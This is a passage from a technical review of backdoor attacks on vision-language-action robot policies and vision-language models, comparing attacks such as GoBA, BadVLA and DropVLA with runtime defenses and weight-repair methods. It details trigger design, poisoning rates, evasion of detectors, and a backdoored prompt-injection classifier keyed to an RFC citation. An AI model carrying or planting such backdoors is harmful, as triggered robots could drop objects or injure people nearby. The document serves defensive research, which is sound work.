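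Some of the figures in *State Backdoor* are hard to interpret. On LIBERO's long tasks, two of the backdoored policies failed 52% and 54% of their clean trials, yet the reported attack success rates were 46% and 43%. If attack success is the share of triggered trials that fail, the trigger made these two policies fail less often. Either the definition or some of the numbers must differ from what the paper states. The comparison of random and reversed actions is clearer, because both versions used the same tasks and policy.

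### Teaching the robot another task

GoBA and BackdoorVLA require much more than a short deviation, because the robot has to complete a task the attacker chose. *TMT* (2026) illustrates the difference on one LIBERO task, where the robot should put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket. With DropVLA, the arm approaches the right object and then opens its gripper. With *BadVLA*, it moves away from the objects. With GoBA, it picks up a box marked as toxic and carries it as smoothly as it would have carried the soup.

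The poisoned demonstrations for BackdoorVLA contain real action sequences from the benchmark, so the movements are physically possible and fit together from one step to the next. Li and colleagues selected one sequence at random for each task. The policy then had to learn when to perform the sequence, but not how to build a new skill from unrelated movements.

The choice of trigger affected the results at least as much as the training did. Averaged over three policies, the attack succeeded in 66.7% of trials with a phrase alone, 46.2% with an object alone and 58.4% with both. In the most extreme case, OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal, the object trigger worked in only 5.3% of trials and the phrase in all of them, with the same ordinary training. The object trigger's failure therefore did not mean that the attacker needed a special loss.

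Some of BackdoorVLA's success may still depend on control over when training stops, which an attacker who only contributes data wouldn't have. Targeted success rose and then fell as training continued, and Li and colleagues chose how long to train each policy partly based on attack performance.

These results partly answer each of the three objections to data poisoning. Long robot tasks are still vulnerable to an attack that needs only one brief action. A single type of input, either an object or a phrase, can be enough to control the movement. An attacker can also make useful poisoned demonstrations without much difficulty by editing real ones. Completing a long malicious task remains much harder, and BackdoorVLA succeeded in only 28% of trials on average on LIBERO-10.

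### What a data-only attacker still needs

An attacker with less access during training may need more access later. In the simulated tests of *DropVLA*, software draws the red dot onto the camera image as the robot lifts an object. In *SilentDrift*, the dot appears when the hand comes within 15 cm of its target. On a real robot, someone would have to alter the camera feed or make a physical marker appear in the right place at the right time.

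The purely visual attack depends heavily on where the trigger appears in the image. When Xu, Li and colleagues moved the dot from the corner to the centre, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. This probably explains much of why the attack succeeded in only 20% of 200 trials on a physical Franka arm, even with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned. The trigger there was a blue cube that stayed still, but its position in the image changed as the arm and camera moved.

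Li and colleagues report the same 20% for this attack on a Franka arm, also over 200 trials. All six people who wrote *DropVLA* also worked on *AttackVLA*, so the two papers may describe the same trials, and the result should not count as independent confirmation.

The attack by Guo and colleagues requires someone who can set the arm's starting position, and they suggest a maintenance technician who recalibrates it. A technician has legitimate access but is unlikely to also control the user's training data, so the attack may require two people or a well-placed insider. GoBA's trigger is easier to supply because it only requires putting an object on the table.

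The attacker also has to get the poisoned demonstrations into the right dataset. Fine-tuning sets are small, so a single demonstration can make up a meaningful share. *SilentDrift*'s 2% figure comes from poisoning one demonstration in a set of 50. The same share of OpenVLA's 970,000 pretraining episodes would be 19,400. These experiments do not show whether the share or the absolute number matters more, so they are weak evidence about poisoning a large pretraining set.

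An attacker who can poison the user's own fine-tuning data has one advantage over the publisher of a backdoored base checkpoint. The model learns the backdoor in the last stage of training, so it doesn't have to survive further training before the robot is deployed.

### Few poisoned examples with full control

An attack can poison very little data and still assume control of training. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations, which for the physical arm meant two per task alongside 200 clean ones, but their attacker also controls training. The attacker first uses the gradients of a frozen policy to adjust the trigger object's appearance, size and position. The attacker then trains separate LoRA adapters on clean and poisoned data, limits the conflict between them and merges both into the policy.

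With the trigger present, an attack that controlled training made the robot complete the attacker's task in 78.2% of trials, averaged over four policies and four LIBERO suites. The best data-only attack in the comparison, BackdoorVLA, reached 15.5%. Most of the gain came from the trigger, so the gap is not strong evidence that attackers need control of training.

The next table separates the two effects for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. Each cell gives clean success followed by success at the attacker's task. The first cell is the GoBA baseline, which used the same basic object and the same target movements.

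| Training | Ordinary trigger | Adjusted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned data mixed in one adapter | 86.2% / 7.6% | 89.2% / 68.8% |
| Separate adapters with controlled updates | 95.2% / 20.4% | 95.2% / 86.4% |

With an ordinary trigger, control of training raised targeted success by only 13 percentage points, while a better trigger raised it by 61 points with a single adapter. Control of training also raised clean success by 6 to 9 points when separate adapters were used. It may therefore be more useful for keeping the policy acceptable to users than for planting the backdoor.

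An attacker who controls only the data might be able to adjust a trigger in the same way, because this requires a copy of a suitable policy, and many policies are public. The attacker would then supply ordinary-looking demonstrations that contain the adjusted trigger object. Huang and colleagues did not test this. Their single-adapter version may also have kept some of their special loss terms, in which case 68.8% would be too high an estimate for an attack that uses data alone.

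Their measurements also suggest that gradient interference is milder than *ATAAT* implies. With mixed training, the gradients of clean and poisoned examples opposed each other 68% of the time, but their average cosine similarity was only −0.10, compared with the −0.4 that Chen and colleagues observed. Separate training raised the average to +0.09, which is consistent with the modest improvement from separate adapters alone.

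Control of training gave no clear advantage in this comparison to an attacker who only wants the robot to fail. Averaged over the four policies, the robot failed its original task in 80% of triggered trials with GoBA, 78% with BackdoorVLA and 77% with *BadVLA*. Unmodified policies failed 13% of the time with the same object present. But *BadVLA* did considerably worse here than in its own experiments, so Huang and colleagues may not have reproduced it at full strength.

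### Fine-tuning services and changes to stored weights

Commercial fine-tuning services fall between these two levels of access. When Zhan and colleagues put the BEAT backdoor into GPT-4o, they chose all the training examples, but OpenAI kept the weights and decided which training methods to offer. On average, the attack succeeded somewhat less often than on the two open models after supervised training alone.

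Through a fine-tuning service, the attacker could not use the contrastive stage, which had eliminated false activations in the open models. Better training data can make up for some of this lost control. Jiao and colleagues also used a fine-tuning service to backdoor GPT-3.5, and they greatly reduced false activations by changing only the training examples.

An attacker who uses such a service cannot publish the resulting weights, so the planner would have to reach its victims as part of a product or through an online interface. The provider also receives every training example and could check them for suspicious patterns, whereas no provider sees the data when an attacker trains an open model on their own hardware.

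An attacker may not need to train the model at all if they can alter its stored weights after training is finished. Zhao and colleagues did this without access to the model's training data or process.

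## Can a backdoor be caught while the robot is running?

A runtime defense monitors a policy while it controls the robot and is meant to respond to a trigger before the arm does harm. In published tests, the best defenses caught almost every run in which a visible patch or object made the robot fail. They did less well when the backdoor gave the robot a different goal on an unfamiliar task. The tests hardly cover triggers outside the camera image.

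### What can a defense see, and how soon?

A defense can check the policy's inputs, its internal activations or the actions it proposes. Checking actions is easiest because it requires no access to the model. Industrial arms already reject or cut short movements that exceed their limits on joint position, speed, torque or contact force.

However, a wrong movement can stay within all of these limits. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, give the example of a robot that inserts a battery the wrong way round. They planted backdoors in a smaller policy, not a foundation model, and ran it on two industrial arms, a FANUC and an xArm. The trigger was an everyday object in the workspace, and the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 trials, typically by making the arm drop a part while lifting it.

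Timing matters as much as access. At each query, the policy receives a new image and predicts an action chunk, which the robot carries out. A defense that needs several queries to raise an alarm lets the robot carry out several bad chunks. The BadVLA backdoor makes the arm drift off course gradually, so an alarm after a few chunks may still prevent a collision. But the DropVLA backdoor opens the gripper almost at once, so a late alarm comes after the object has fallen.

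The need for speed also rules out some older methods. STRIP, a defense designed for image classifiers, runs the model repeatedly on altered copies of each input and compares the results. *TMT* left it out of its tests on a physical arm because the repeated runs were too slow for the robot.

### Compression and noise

The simplest defense alters every image before it reaches the policy, to try to destroy the trigger. *BadVLA* and Zhou et al. each tested their own attacks against JPEG compression and random noise. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites at the strongest settings.

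| Treatment of the images | *BadVLA*: clean success / ASR | INFUSE: clean success / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% / 98.8% | 95.0% / 95.3% |
| Strong compression | 95.2% / 97.7% | 90.8% / 87.5% |
| Strong noise | 91.3% / 94.1% | 91.5% / 91.5% |

Even these small drops in the composite ASR overstate the benefit. At both settings, the *BadVLA* scores are consistent with a triggered success rate of zero, so the noise lowered the score only by reducing clean success. Compression, however, slightly weakened the INFUSE trigger. The averages imply that triggered success rose from about 3% to 7%, while clean success fell by 4 points.

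Fu and colleagues repeated both treatments on both backdoors, and the robot failed in all 8,000 triggered episodes. Noise also cut the *BadVLA* policy's success rate on the long tasks of LIBERO-10 from 94% to 85% when the trigger was absent.

Zhou and colleagues explain that an object trigger does not depend on fine pixel detail. A blue mug is still recognizable in a compressed image, and a policy that can find a bowl in that image can find the mug too. The *BadVLA* tests apparently used a block of pixels, which is also too large and coarse for compression to remove. Image processing strong enough to hide either trigger would probably also hide the objects the robot needs to see.

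Cleaning only part of the image avoids some of this damage. Zhang and colleagues used clean demonstrations to mark out the objects involved in a task. Their defense then looks for regions outside that area where the policy's attention is suspiciously concentrated, and paints over them. The robot completed a sorting task in all five trials with the trigger present, although the attack also took effect in one. On an embedded computer, the defense slowed the robot from 32 task cycles in ten minutes to 29. It cannot remove a trigger that sits on a task object, and five trials are too few to show how reliable it is.

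### TrustVLA: testing which region causes the problem

Fu and colleagues' defense, TrustVLA (July 2026), repaints an image region only after checking that it is what disturbs the policy. It works on a downloaded policy without changing its parameters. The user needs access to the policy's internal activations and a small set of clean episodes, but no examples of the trigger.

TrustVLA first measures how the policy responds to each patch of the image. At each layer, it passes the patch's features through the language model's output layer, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. If $V$ is the number of tokens and $E$ is the sum of the exponentials of their scores, the patch's uncertainty is

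$$u = \frac{V}{E+2V}$$

The uncertainty is close to one half when $E$ is small and close to zero when $E$ is large. It normally differs from patch to patch, but the trigger makes it more uniform. Suppose two patches have $E = V$ and $E = 3V$, giving uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If the trigger multiplies both values of $E$ by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05.

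TrustVLA combines several such measurements into one risk score, which rises when uncertainty is unusually low, $E$ is unusually large, or uncertainty in the first layer varies unusually across the image. It uses clean episodes to determine what counts as unusual and to set the alarm threshold.

To find the cause of an alarm, the defense picks out image patches that receive more attention in the late layers than in the model as a whole and groups them into small regions, each covering at most about 6% of the image. It then masks each region in turn and recalculates the risk score. A region is a plausible trigger only if masking it brings the score back to normal. Attention alone is unreliable because a policy also attends to the objects it is handling. In a separate ablation on *BadVLA*, repainting the regions selected by attention gave a triggered success rate of 74%, compared with 88% for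 the full method.

Finally, TrustVLA fills in the chosen region from its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy. If no region passes the test, TrustVLA reports the problem instead of choosing one anyway.

The table shows OpenVLA's success rates with TrustVLA running, measured over 500 episodes per condition in each suite. Without the defense, the robot completed no tasks when the trigger was present.

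| Suite | *BadVLA*: clean / triggered | INFUSE: clean / triggered |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.2% / 97.6% | 97.4% / 97.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.0% / 90.6% | 98.0% / 97.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.8% / 88.6% | 95.0% / 93.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.8% / 84.0% | 92.4% / 86.6% |

TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered episodes with *BadVLA* and all 2,000 with INFUSE, and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean episodes. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from finding or repainting the trigger region. When Fu and colleagues gave TrustVLA the exact location of the *BadVLA* trigger, average triggered success rose from 90% to 96%. In a smaller test on LIBERO-10, the failures were concentrated in two cluttered tasks, where repainting may have altered the image of objects the robot needed.

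The defense was less effective on π0.5. With the *BadVLA* backdoor, it raised the success rate with the trigger present from almost zero to between 82% and 91% on three suites, but only to 61% on LIBERO-10, where the same policy succeeded 80% of the time without the trigger. On a physical six-joint arm with a purple block as the trigger, successes in 30 trials rose from 1 to 15 on one task and from 1 to 24 on another. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy succeeded 17 and 28 times, respectively.

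Monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds per query, while the policy itself took more than 100. In triggered episodes, monitoring added 16 to 50 milliseconds on average, but the search for the region seems to have run in only 3% to 8% of queries, so each search probably took about 0.4 seconds. During each search, the robot would have to wait or keep moving without a checked image.

The absence of false alarms may not carry over to a real workplace. When calibrated on only five clean samples, the score wrongly flagged 17% of other clean samples, compared with 2.5% when calibrated on 40. Fu and colleagues saw no false alarms when they added harmless, plain white and grey patches to the scene, but they tested this in 40 episodes of a single task and did not report a similar test with unfamiliar objects.

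### TMT: detection on unfamiliar tasks

When a robot starts a new task, a detector may mistake the unfamiliar objects and movements for an attack. *TMT* (October 2026) addresses this with two small networks trained on clean runs of the policy. The defender needs access to the policy's internal activations, but not triggered examples or a clean copy of the policy.

The first network learns what the tokens entering the policy's backbone normally look like. Its training resembles flow matching. It receives a mixture of real tokens $X$ and random noise $\varepsilon$ and learns to predict $\varepsilon - X$. When the robot is running, the network receives the tokens without noise. Since the noise averages zero, the best prediction is then $-X$, and the risk score is the average squared error

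$$s = \frac{\|X + f(X, c)\|^2}{Nd}$$

Here $f$ is the network's prediction, $c$ is the average of the tokens from the previous query, and $Nd$ is the number of values in $X$. The score is small for familiar tokens and tends to be larger for tokens unlike those in training. Calculating it takes about 3 milliseconds.

The second network predicts how the tokens change from one layer of the backbone to the next. A triggered scene may look fairly ordinary at the input, but the model may process it unusually, making this prediction less accurate. TMT raises an alarm if either network's score exceeds its threshold.

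*TMT* trained the detector on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other seven, with OpenVLA-OFT as the policy. It also ran TrustVLA on the same attacks. The delay is the average number of queries between the trigger's appearance and the alarm, counting only runs that TMT detected.

| Attack | TMT: detected / false alarms | TMT: delay | TrustVLA: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 100% / 0.6% | 0 | 100% / 0.6% |
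| GoBA | 83.4% / 8.6% | 0.3 | 18.0% / 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% / 0% | 5.7 | 0.4% / 0.4% |

Unfamiliar tasks only partly explain TrustVLA's poor results. Even with clean runs from every task, it detected only 19% of GoBA runs and 10% of DropVLA runs. Fu and colleagues designed their risk score around *BadVLA* and INFUSE, and other backdoors may not leave the same signs. These results call for some caution because *TMT* adapted a rival method and describes the comparison as post-hoc.

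General methods for detecting robot failures had a similar weakness. One of them, ReDiffuser, detected every *BadVLA* run on the unfamiliar tasks but only 15% of GoBA runs. GoBA causes smooth, purposeful movements that show little sign of failure.

With a false alarm rate of 8.6%, TMT would needlessly stop a robot that performs 200 tasks a day about 17 times a day. If one run in 1,000 contained a GoBA trigger, about 99% of the alarms would be false, and an operator might soon ignore them. For DropVLA, the false alarm rate was zero, but the delay was 5.7 queries, by which time the gripper has probably already dropped whatever it was holding.

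TMT's results on unfamiliar tasks also depend on an earlier detection on a familiar task. The detector must flag and statistically confirm a suspicious run there before it chooses the one pair of adjacent layers that its second network monitors. The first network alone detected only 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15% of DropVLA runs on unfamiliar tasks. The defender may therefore have little protection on unfamiliar tasks until the robot has encountered the trigger on a familiar one.

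When TMT had clean runs from all the tasks, it detected 95% of GoBA runs and all DropVLA runs, with false alarm rates of about 1%. This result is the more relevant one for a robot that repeats a fixed set of jobs.

TMT performed similarly on two other policies with the GoBA backdoor. On unfamiliar tasks, it detected 88% of triggered runs on π0.5 and 83% on VLA-Adapter, with false alarm rates below 1%. But its average delay on VLA-Adapter was almost ten queries, which could be long enough for the robot to pick up the wrong object.

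On a physical WidowX AI arm running π0.5, TMT detected every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. A much simpler detector, which monitors only the robot's state, did equally well in this test but caught less than 1% of GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks in simulation. The physical test may therefore have been easy. With only 30 runs per task, the actual false alarm rate could also still be several percent.

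### Removing a backdoor after an incident

An alarm can stop the robot but leaves the backdoor in place. *TMT* also describes a preliminary way to remove the backdoor once the defender knows the trigger. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored policy as a teacher and trains a second copy as the student.

The method needs matching observations with and without the trigger. The teacher looks at the clean scene and chooses an action, and the defender carries out this action in both the clean scene and an otherwise identical one that contains the trigger. If $o$ is the clean observation, $\tilde{o}$ the triggered one, $\pi$ the teacher and $\pi_\psi$ the student, training reduces

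$$\|\pi_\psi(o)-\pi(o)\|^2 + \|\pi_\psi(\tilde{o})-\pi(o)\|^2$$

The first term preserves the student's ordinary skills, and the second trains it to ignore the trigger. Together they form the attacker's joint objective, with the normal action in place of the malicious one. This training doesn't require a clean reference policy because the backdoored policy still behaves well when the trigger isn't in its input.

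| Attack, LIBERO-10 | Before: clean / triggered success | After: clean / triggered success |
|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 94.0% / 0% | 91.8% / 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% / 0.4% | 94.6% / 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% / 0% | 94.4% / 95.5% |

The defender has to reproduce the trigger many times, which is easy in a simulator but laborious on a real robot. An alarm from TMT doesn't identify the trigger, so someone would first have to work out what set off the alarm. The student learns to ignore only the triggers in its training data, so a policy with several backdoors might keep the others.

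### Rebuilding the image from its visual tokens

Li, Fu and colleagues proposed an earlier defense, Bera, in *When Attention Betrays* (February 2026). Several of them also worked on TrustVLA, and both defenses find and replace a suspicious part of the image. Bera identifies that part from the visual tokens, the features the vision encoder produces for each image patch.

The defender first collects clean episodes in which the robot succeeded and calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their visual tokens. Bera then measures how far each new token $b$ lies from the normal ones:

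$$s = (b-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(b-\mu)$$

This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If two independent features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, a shift of 0.5 adds 25 to the distance for the first feature and 0.25 for the second.

Next, Bera sorts the tokens into six groups by how much attention they receive in the middle and late layers, and selects the group that receives the most attention. It treats a token as part of the trigger only if the token is in that group and is unusually far from the normal tokens. Li and colleagues chose six groups to match the robot arm's six joints, but it is unclear why the number of joints should matter for an image.

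Bera then masks the selected patches, and a separate decoder redraws them using the rest of the image. The policy receives only the redrawn image, so the trigger no longer causes the malicious action. This requires no change to the policy's parameters, but the defender has to fine-tune the decoder beforehand on images from the robot's own tasks.

Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots in four tasks, such as grasping a drink can and shaking hands, with 30 trials per condition. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered trials in which the robot performed the attacker's unsafe action, such as hitting a table.

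| Policy | Clean success: without / with Bera | ASR: without / with Bera |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 82.5% / 80.0% | 93.3% / 5.0% |
| DexGraspVLA | 87.5% / 85.8% | 93.3% / 8.3% |

Stopping the unsafe action did not always lead the robot to perform the intended one. With Bera running, DexGraspVLA completed its ordinary task in 74% of triggered trials. In about 17%, it seems to have done neither what the user wanted nor what the attacker wanted.

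The choice of patches to mask makes a large difference. DeDe, an older method, also masks and reconstructs images but selects the patches at random. It left the attack success rate at 49% on OpenVLA and 39% on DexGraspVLA.

Li and colleagues give no false alarm rate or delay for Bera. The small drop in success on clean inputs suggests unnecessary repairs did little harm in these tasks. The delay may have mattered less than in the LIBERO tests, because each demonstration pairs a single image, taken before the arm moves, with the whole movement to the grasp. A policy that needs a new image every fraction of a second would leave much less time for reconstruction.

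### Which triggers would these defenses miss?

A trigger phrase in the instruction leaves the image unchanged, so TrustVLA and Bera would have nothing to erase. TMT can also examine the instruction's tokens. However, its DropVLA test always paired the word "carefully" with a red dot in the image, so the result does not show whether TMT would detect a text trigger alone.

Repainting the image also cannot hide the starting joint position that triggers State Backdoor or the foot pressure that triggers *StepTrigger*. A detector that reads internal activations might notice such triggers if the signals pass through the layers it monitors, but none of these three defenses was tested against them.

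A trigger that is an ordinary part of the scene is hard to remove even when it is visible. If an upside-down cup is both the trigger and the object the robot should pick up, erasing it makes the task impossible. Fu and colleagues say that TrustVLA should stop the robot in such cases. Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap that suited the scene than against the checkerboard.

Erasing a trigger can also be dangerous. One of the background triggers in *FlowHijack* was a person wearing a watch. A defense that painted over part of that person could restore the robot's normal behaviour but hide someone the robot should avoid. Stopping the robot would be safer than repairing the image.

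Attackers can also build backdoors to avoid detection. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports attacks designed to be harder for generic detectors to catch. Fu and colleagues ran a small test of TrustVLA against a backdoor trained specifically to evade it, and TrustVLA detected all 50 triggered episodes at each of two settings. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one attack on one LIBERO suite, and an attacker could try many variations before releasing a checkpoint.

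## Can a downloaded checkpoint be checked or cleaned before use?

Before putting a checkpoint on a robot, a user can run benchmarks, scan the files and verify the publisher's signature, but a backdoored checkpoint can pass all three checks. Methods that repair the weights have removed nearly every backdoor in some tests on vision-language models. Most of these methods need a trusted earlier version of the model, and researchers have hardly tested them on robot policies.

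### Benchmarks and file scanners

A benchmark can reveal a trigger only if it contains that trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can measure accuracy on past applications, but such spot checks miss wrong decisions on rare inputs.

A user could add unusual objects to the test scenes, but the search would be slow. Suppose each of 500 scenes contains one object drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and one object on the list is the trigger. The chance that the trigger appears in any scene is 39%. If it appears once, it causes one extra failure, which would be hard to notice because a policy with a 95% success rate already fails about 25 times. The user would have to test every object repeatedly, and with different phrases if the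 backdoor needs both an object and a phrase.

File scanners don't detect these backdoors, because they search for malicious code and the backdoor is in the model's weights. File formats such as safetensors exclude code but can still store backdoored weights.

### Signatures and official requirements

To sign a checkpoint, a publisher computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the files) and signs it with a private key. The user recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so a valid signature shows that the key's owner signed exactly these files.

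Checking a checkpoint's signature protects against someone who alters the checkpoint after its release. It would detect the bit-flip attack by Zhao and colleagues if the attacker changed the signed file, but not if the attacker changed the parameters in memory after loading. In most of the attacks described here, however, the attacker is the supplier and can sign the backdoored checkpoint.

A stronger guarantee would be proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that let a supplier prove it ran a particular algorithm correctly. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because an attacker can hide a backdoor there. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, which would be a heavy burden for a model like OpenVLA. This approach also works best when the customer specifies the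 training, but many customers want the supplier's expertise as well as its hardware.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address the manipulation of training data and pre-trained components, but the article doesn't prescribe a particular test for backdoors in a checkpoint.

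### Resetting part of the model

A user who suspects that the weights were tampered with can try to undo some of the changes. Zhou and colleagues tested their INFUSE backdoor against a defense they call ΔW auditing, which resets a fraction of the model's modules. The attack success rate (ASR) was 95.3% without the defense, 94.6% after resetting 5% of the modules, and 90.4% after resetting 20%. Clean success fell from 95.0% to 93.2%.

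These averages imply that the audit raised the policy's success rate with the trigger present only from about 3% to 6%, so it would hardly help a user whose robot encounters the trigger. But Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they chose the modules or what values they restored, so the test is weak evidence of how well a carefully targeted audit would work.

If the base checkpoint itself contains the backdoor, a user who compares the model before and after their own fine-tuning sees only their own changes, and resetting a module to its downloaded values restores the attacker's version. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future defenses could look for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. That signal may be weak, since they also found that the vision encoder and the language backbone hardly change when users fine-tune a clean model.

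### Restoring fragile channels in the projector

*Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Perturb-Select-Restore, which restores selected channels of the projector, the part that passes visual features to the language model. The method is for attacks that change only the projector. The defender needs a trusted copy of the original projector and 256 clean examples, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

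Liu and colleagues found that backdoored projectors were unusually fragile. When they made small changes to the weights, chosen to do as much harm as possible, the loss on clean examples rose more for three backdoored projectors than for a clean one. Their method looks for the channels responsible, where a channel is one output of a layer together with the weights that produce it. It temporarily replaces each channel's output $u_i$ with

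$$\tilde{u}_i = \theta_i(1+\delta_i)\,u_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is a disturbance of at most 1.6%, and $\theta_i$ is a robustness score between 0 and 1. The method alternates between two steps:

1. It chooses the disturbances that raise the clean loss most.
2. It adjusts the scores to lower the clean loss, both with and without the disturbances, while a penalty pushes every score towards zero.

Lowering a channel's score also shrinks its disturbance. If the output is 10, a 1.6% disturbance changes the result by 0.16 at a score of 1 and by 0.08 at a score of 0.5, so fragile channels tend to end up with low scores. The method then copies the original weights back into the lowest-scoring channels of each layer (30% in the standard setting) and leaves the others unchanged.

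The tests covered two vision-language models, two tasks and six attacks, all of which made the model write a fixed sentence. The ASR was above 90% in every case before the repair and at most 1.7% after it. The table gives averages over the six attacks for image captioning.

| Treatment | LLaVA-1.5: ASR | Qwen3-VL: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 48.9% | 48.1% |
| Restoring randomly chosen channels | 12.9% | 41.0% |
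| Perturb-Select-Restore | 0.8% | 0.5% |

On LLaVA-1.5, restoring randomly chosen projector channels removed most of the backdoor, which suggests that much of the benefit on that model comes from restoring some channels, regardless of which ones. The choice of channels mattered more on Qwen3-VL.

Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated the three attacks whose triggers alter the whole image but hardly affected the three that use a visible patch, a difference lost in the averages. The pattern did not hold consistently for question answering. If it applied to robots, clean fine-tuning would probably do little against a backdoor triggered by an object such as a mug on a table, which is more like a patch than a faint change to the whole image.

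Restoring every channel removed the backdoor completely but also erased what the projector had learned about captioning. In the four Qwen3-VL tests where Liu and colleagues tried this, the caption score fell to 69, compared with 123 to 126 when they restored 30% of the channels. The standard repair also worked against attackers who simulated it during training, leaving an attack success rate of at most 2.9%.

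Liu and colleagues did not test this repair on a robot policy. The *BadVLA* attack on OpenVLA would be a good first test, because its first stage changes only the projector, and the original projector is public. But its second stage adapts the rest of the policy to the altered projector, so restoring the original channels might disrupt the robot's ordinary movements as well as the backdoor. INFUSE would be harder to undo this way, because it also changes the vision encoder and the language backbone.

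### Removing hijacked directions

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents OrthoPurify, a method that can repair any part of a model that the attacker has fine-tuned. The method starts from the difference between each suspect weight matrix and the original, $\Delta W = W_{\text{bd}} - W_{\text{pre}}$. It uses singular value decomposition to break this difference into directions and keeps the ten that contribute most.

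The defender also needs to know what honest fine-tuning would have changed. To estimate this, Yang and colleagues fine-tune the original for just eight steps on 64 clean examples and extract ten directions from that change too. They then compare the two sets. Directions in the suspect model that lie more than 50° from the clean ones count as "hijacked". If the columns of $D$ are these directions, the repaired matrix is

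$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W\, D D^\top$$

Suppose one row of $\Delta W$ is (3, 1), benign fine-tuning changes the weights along (1, 0), and the hijacked direction is (0, 1). The repair removes the row's component along the hijacked direction, leaving (3, 0).

The repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in 24 combinations of model, task and attack, where it had been between 82% and 100%. Each test used 512 images, so the true rates could still be a fraction of a percent. In one timing test, the repair took 46 seconds on a single graphics card.

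The choice of directions matters. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, the method removed three to seven of the ten directions, and the removed directions together carried only 3% to 15% of the energy of the change (its summed squares). Removing the same number of directions at random left an average ASR of 37% to 71%, depending on the attack.

OrthoPurify also worked on backdoors outside the projector. The ASR fell from 100% to 0% when the attacker had fine-tuned the whole model, and to at most 1.6% when the attacker had used LoRA. When the backdoor was in the vision encoder alone, the ASR fell from 97% to 7%. The repair usually preserved performance on clean inputs, but accuracy on one question-answering test dropped from 70% to 61%.

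An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold from 50° to 20° to counter this, the attack success rate again fell to 0%. In practice, a defender wouldn't know that the attacker had adapted, so Yang and colleagues suggest always using the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance.

The evidence for the two repair methods is not fully independent, because the papers share two authors and test the same six kinds of attack. Their results also differ for a simple baseline, clean fine-tuning, which left one of these attacks on LLaVA-1.5 captioning with an ASR of 0% in Liu and colleagues' test and 93% in Yang and colleagues' test. The effect of clean fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on the details, as it did for robot policies.

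OrthoPurify has not been tested on a robot either, but it would suit the *FlowHijack* scenario because the user can download the original π0 and record a few clean demonstrations. The main doubt is whether a robot backdoor also occupies a few separate directions. The attacks in these tests only had to produce one sentence, while a robot backdoor may have to produce movements that depend on the scene.

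A poisoned base checkpoint is a harder case because the user may have no trusted version of it. OpenVLA was built from Prismatic, which is public, but the difference between the two models includes everything OpenVLA learned about controlling robots. Eight training steps on 64 examples would probably be a poor guide to such a large change.

### Checking and steering LoRA adapters

An adapter is easier to isolate than a full checkpoint because the user can verify the base model by its hash, which leaves only the adapter suspect. If the attacker has merged the adapter into the weights, as Huang and colleagues did in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, a user with the original model can still recover the combined change by subtracting the original weights.

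In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested two ways of detecting a backdoored adapter. The adapters turned a small language model into a classifier for prompt injections, inputs that try to hijack another AI system. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", made the classifier label a malicious prompt as harmless. Twenty-five poisoned training examples were enough to make the trigger work every time, while accuracy on prompts without it stayed around 95%.

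The behavioural test puts many phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often each one changes the verdict. It flags an adapter if one phrase changes the verdict unusually often or if the average rate across phrases is high. When the test included phrases similar to the trigger, it separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. Without such phrases, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters and raised no false alarms.

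It is hard to predict which phrases are similar enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor. The backdoor responded to 96% of malicious prompts preceded by a different RFC citation, but to only 17% of those preceded by citations of other standards in the same format. On a different base model, the same training data produced a backdoor that responded to any phrase beginning with "per". A longer trigger made mostly of common words produced a backdoor that no other category of phrase activated, and in that case the search for a phrase that stood out failed.

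A robot version of this test would try many objects and phrases in a simulator and would face the same difficulty. Green and blue mugs hardly triggered the red-mug backdoor that Zhao and colleagues planted, so a test set whose only mug was blue would have missed it.

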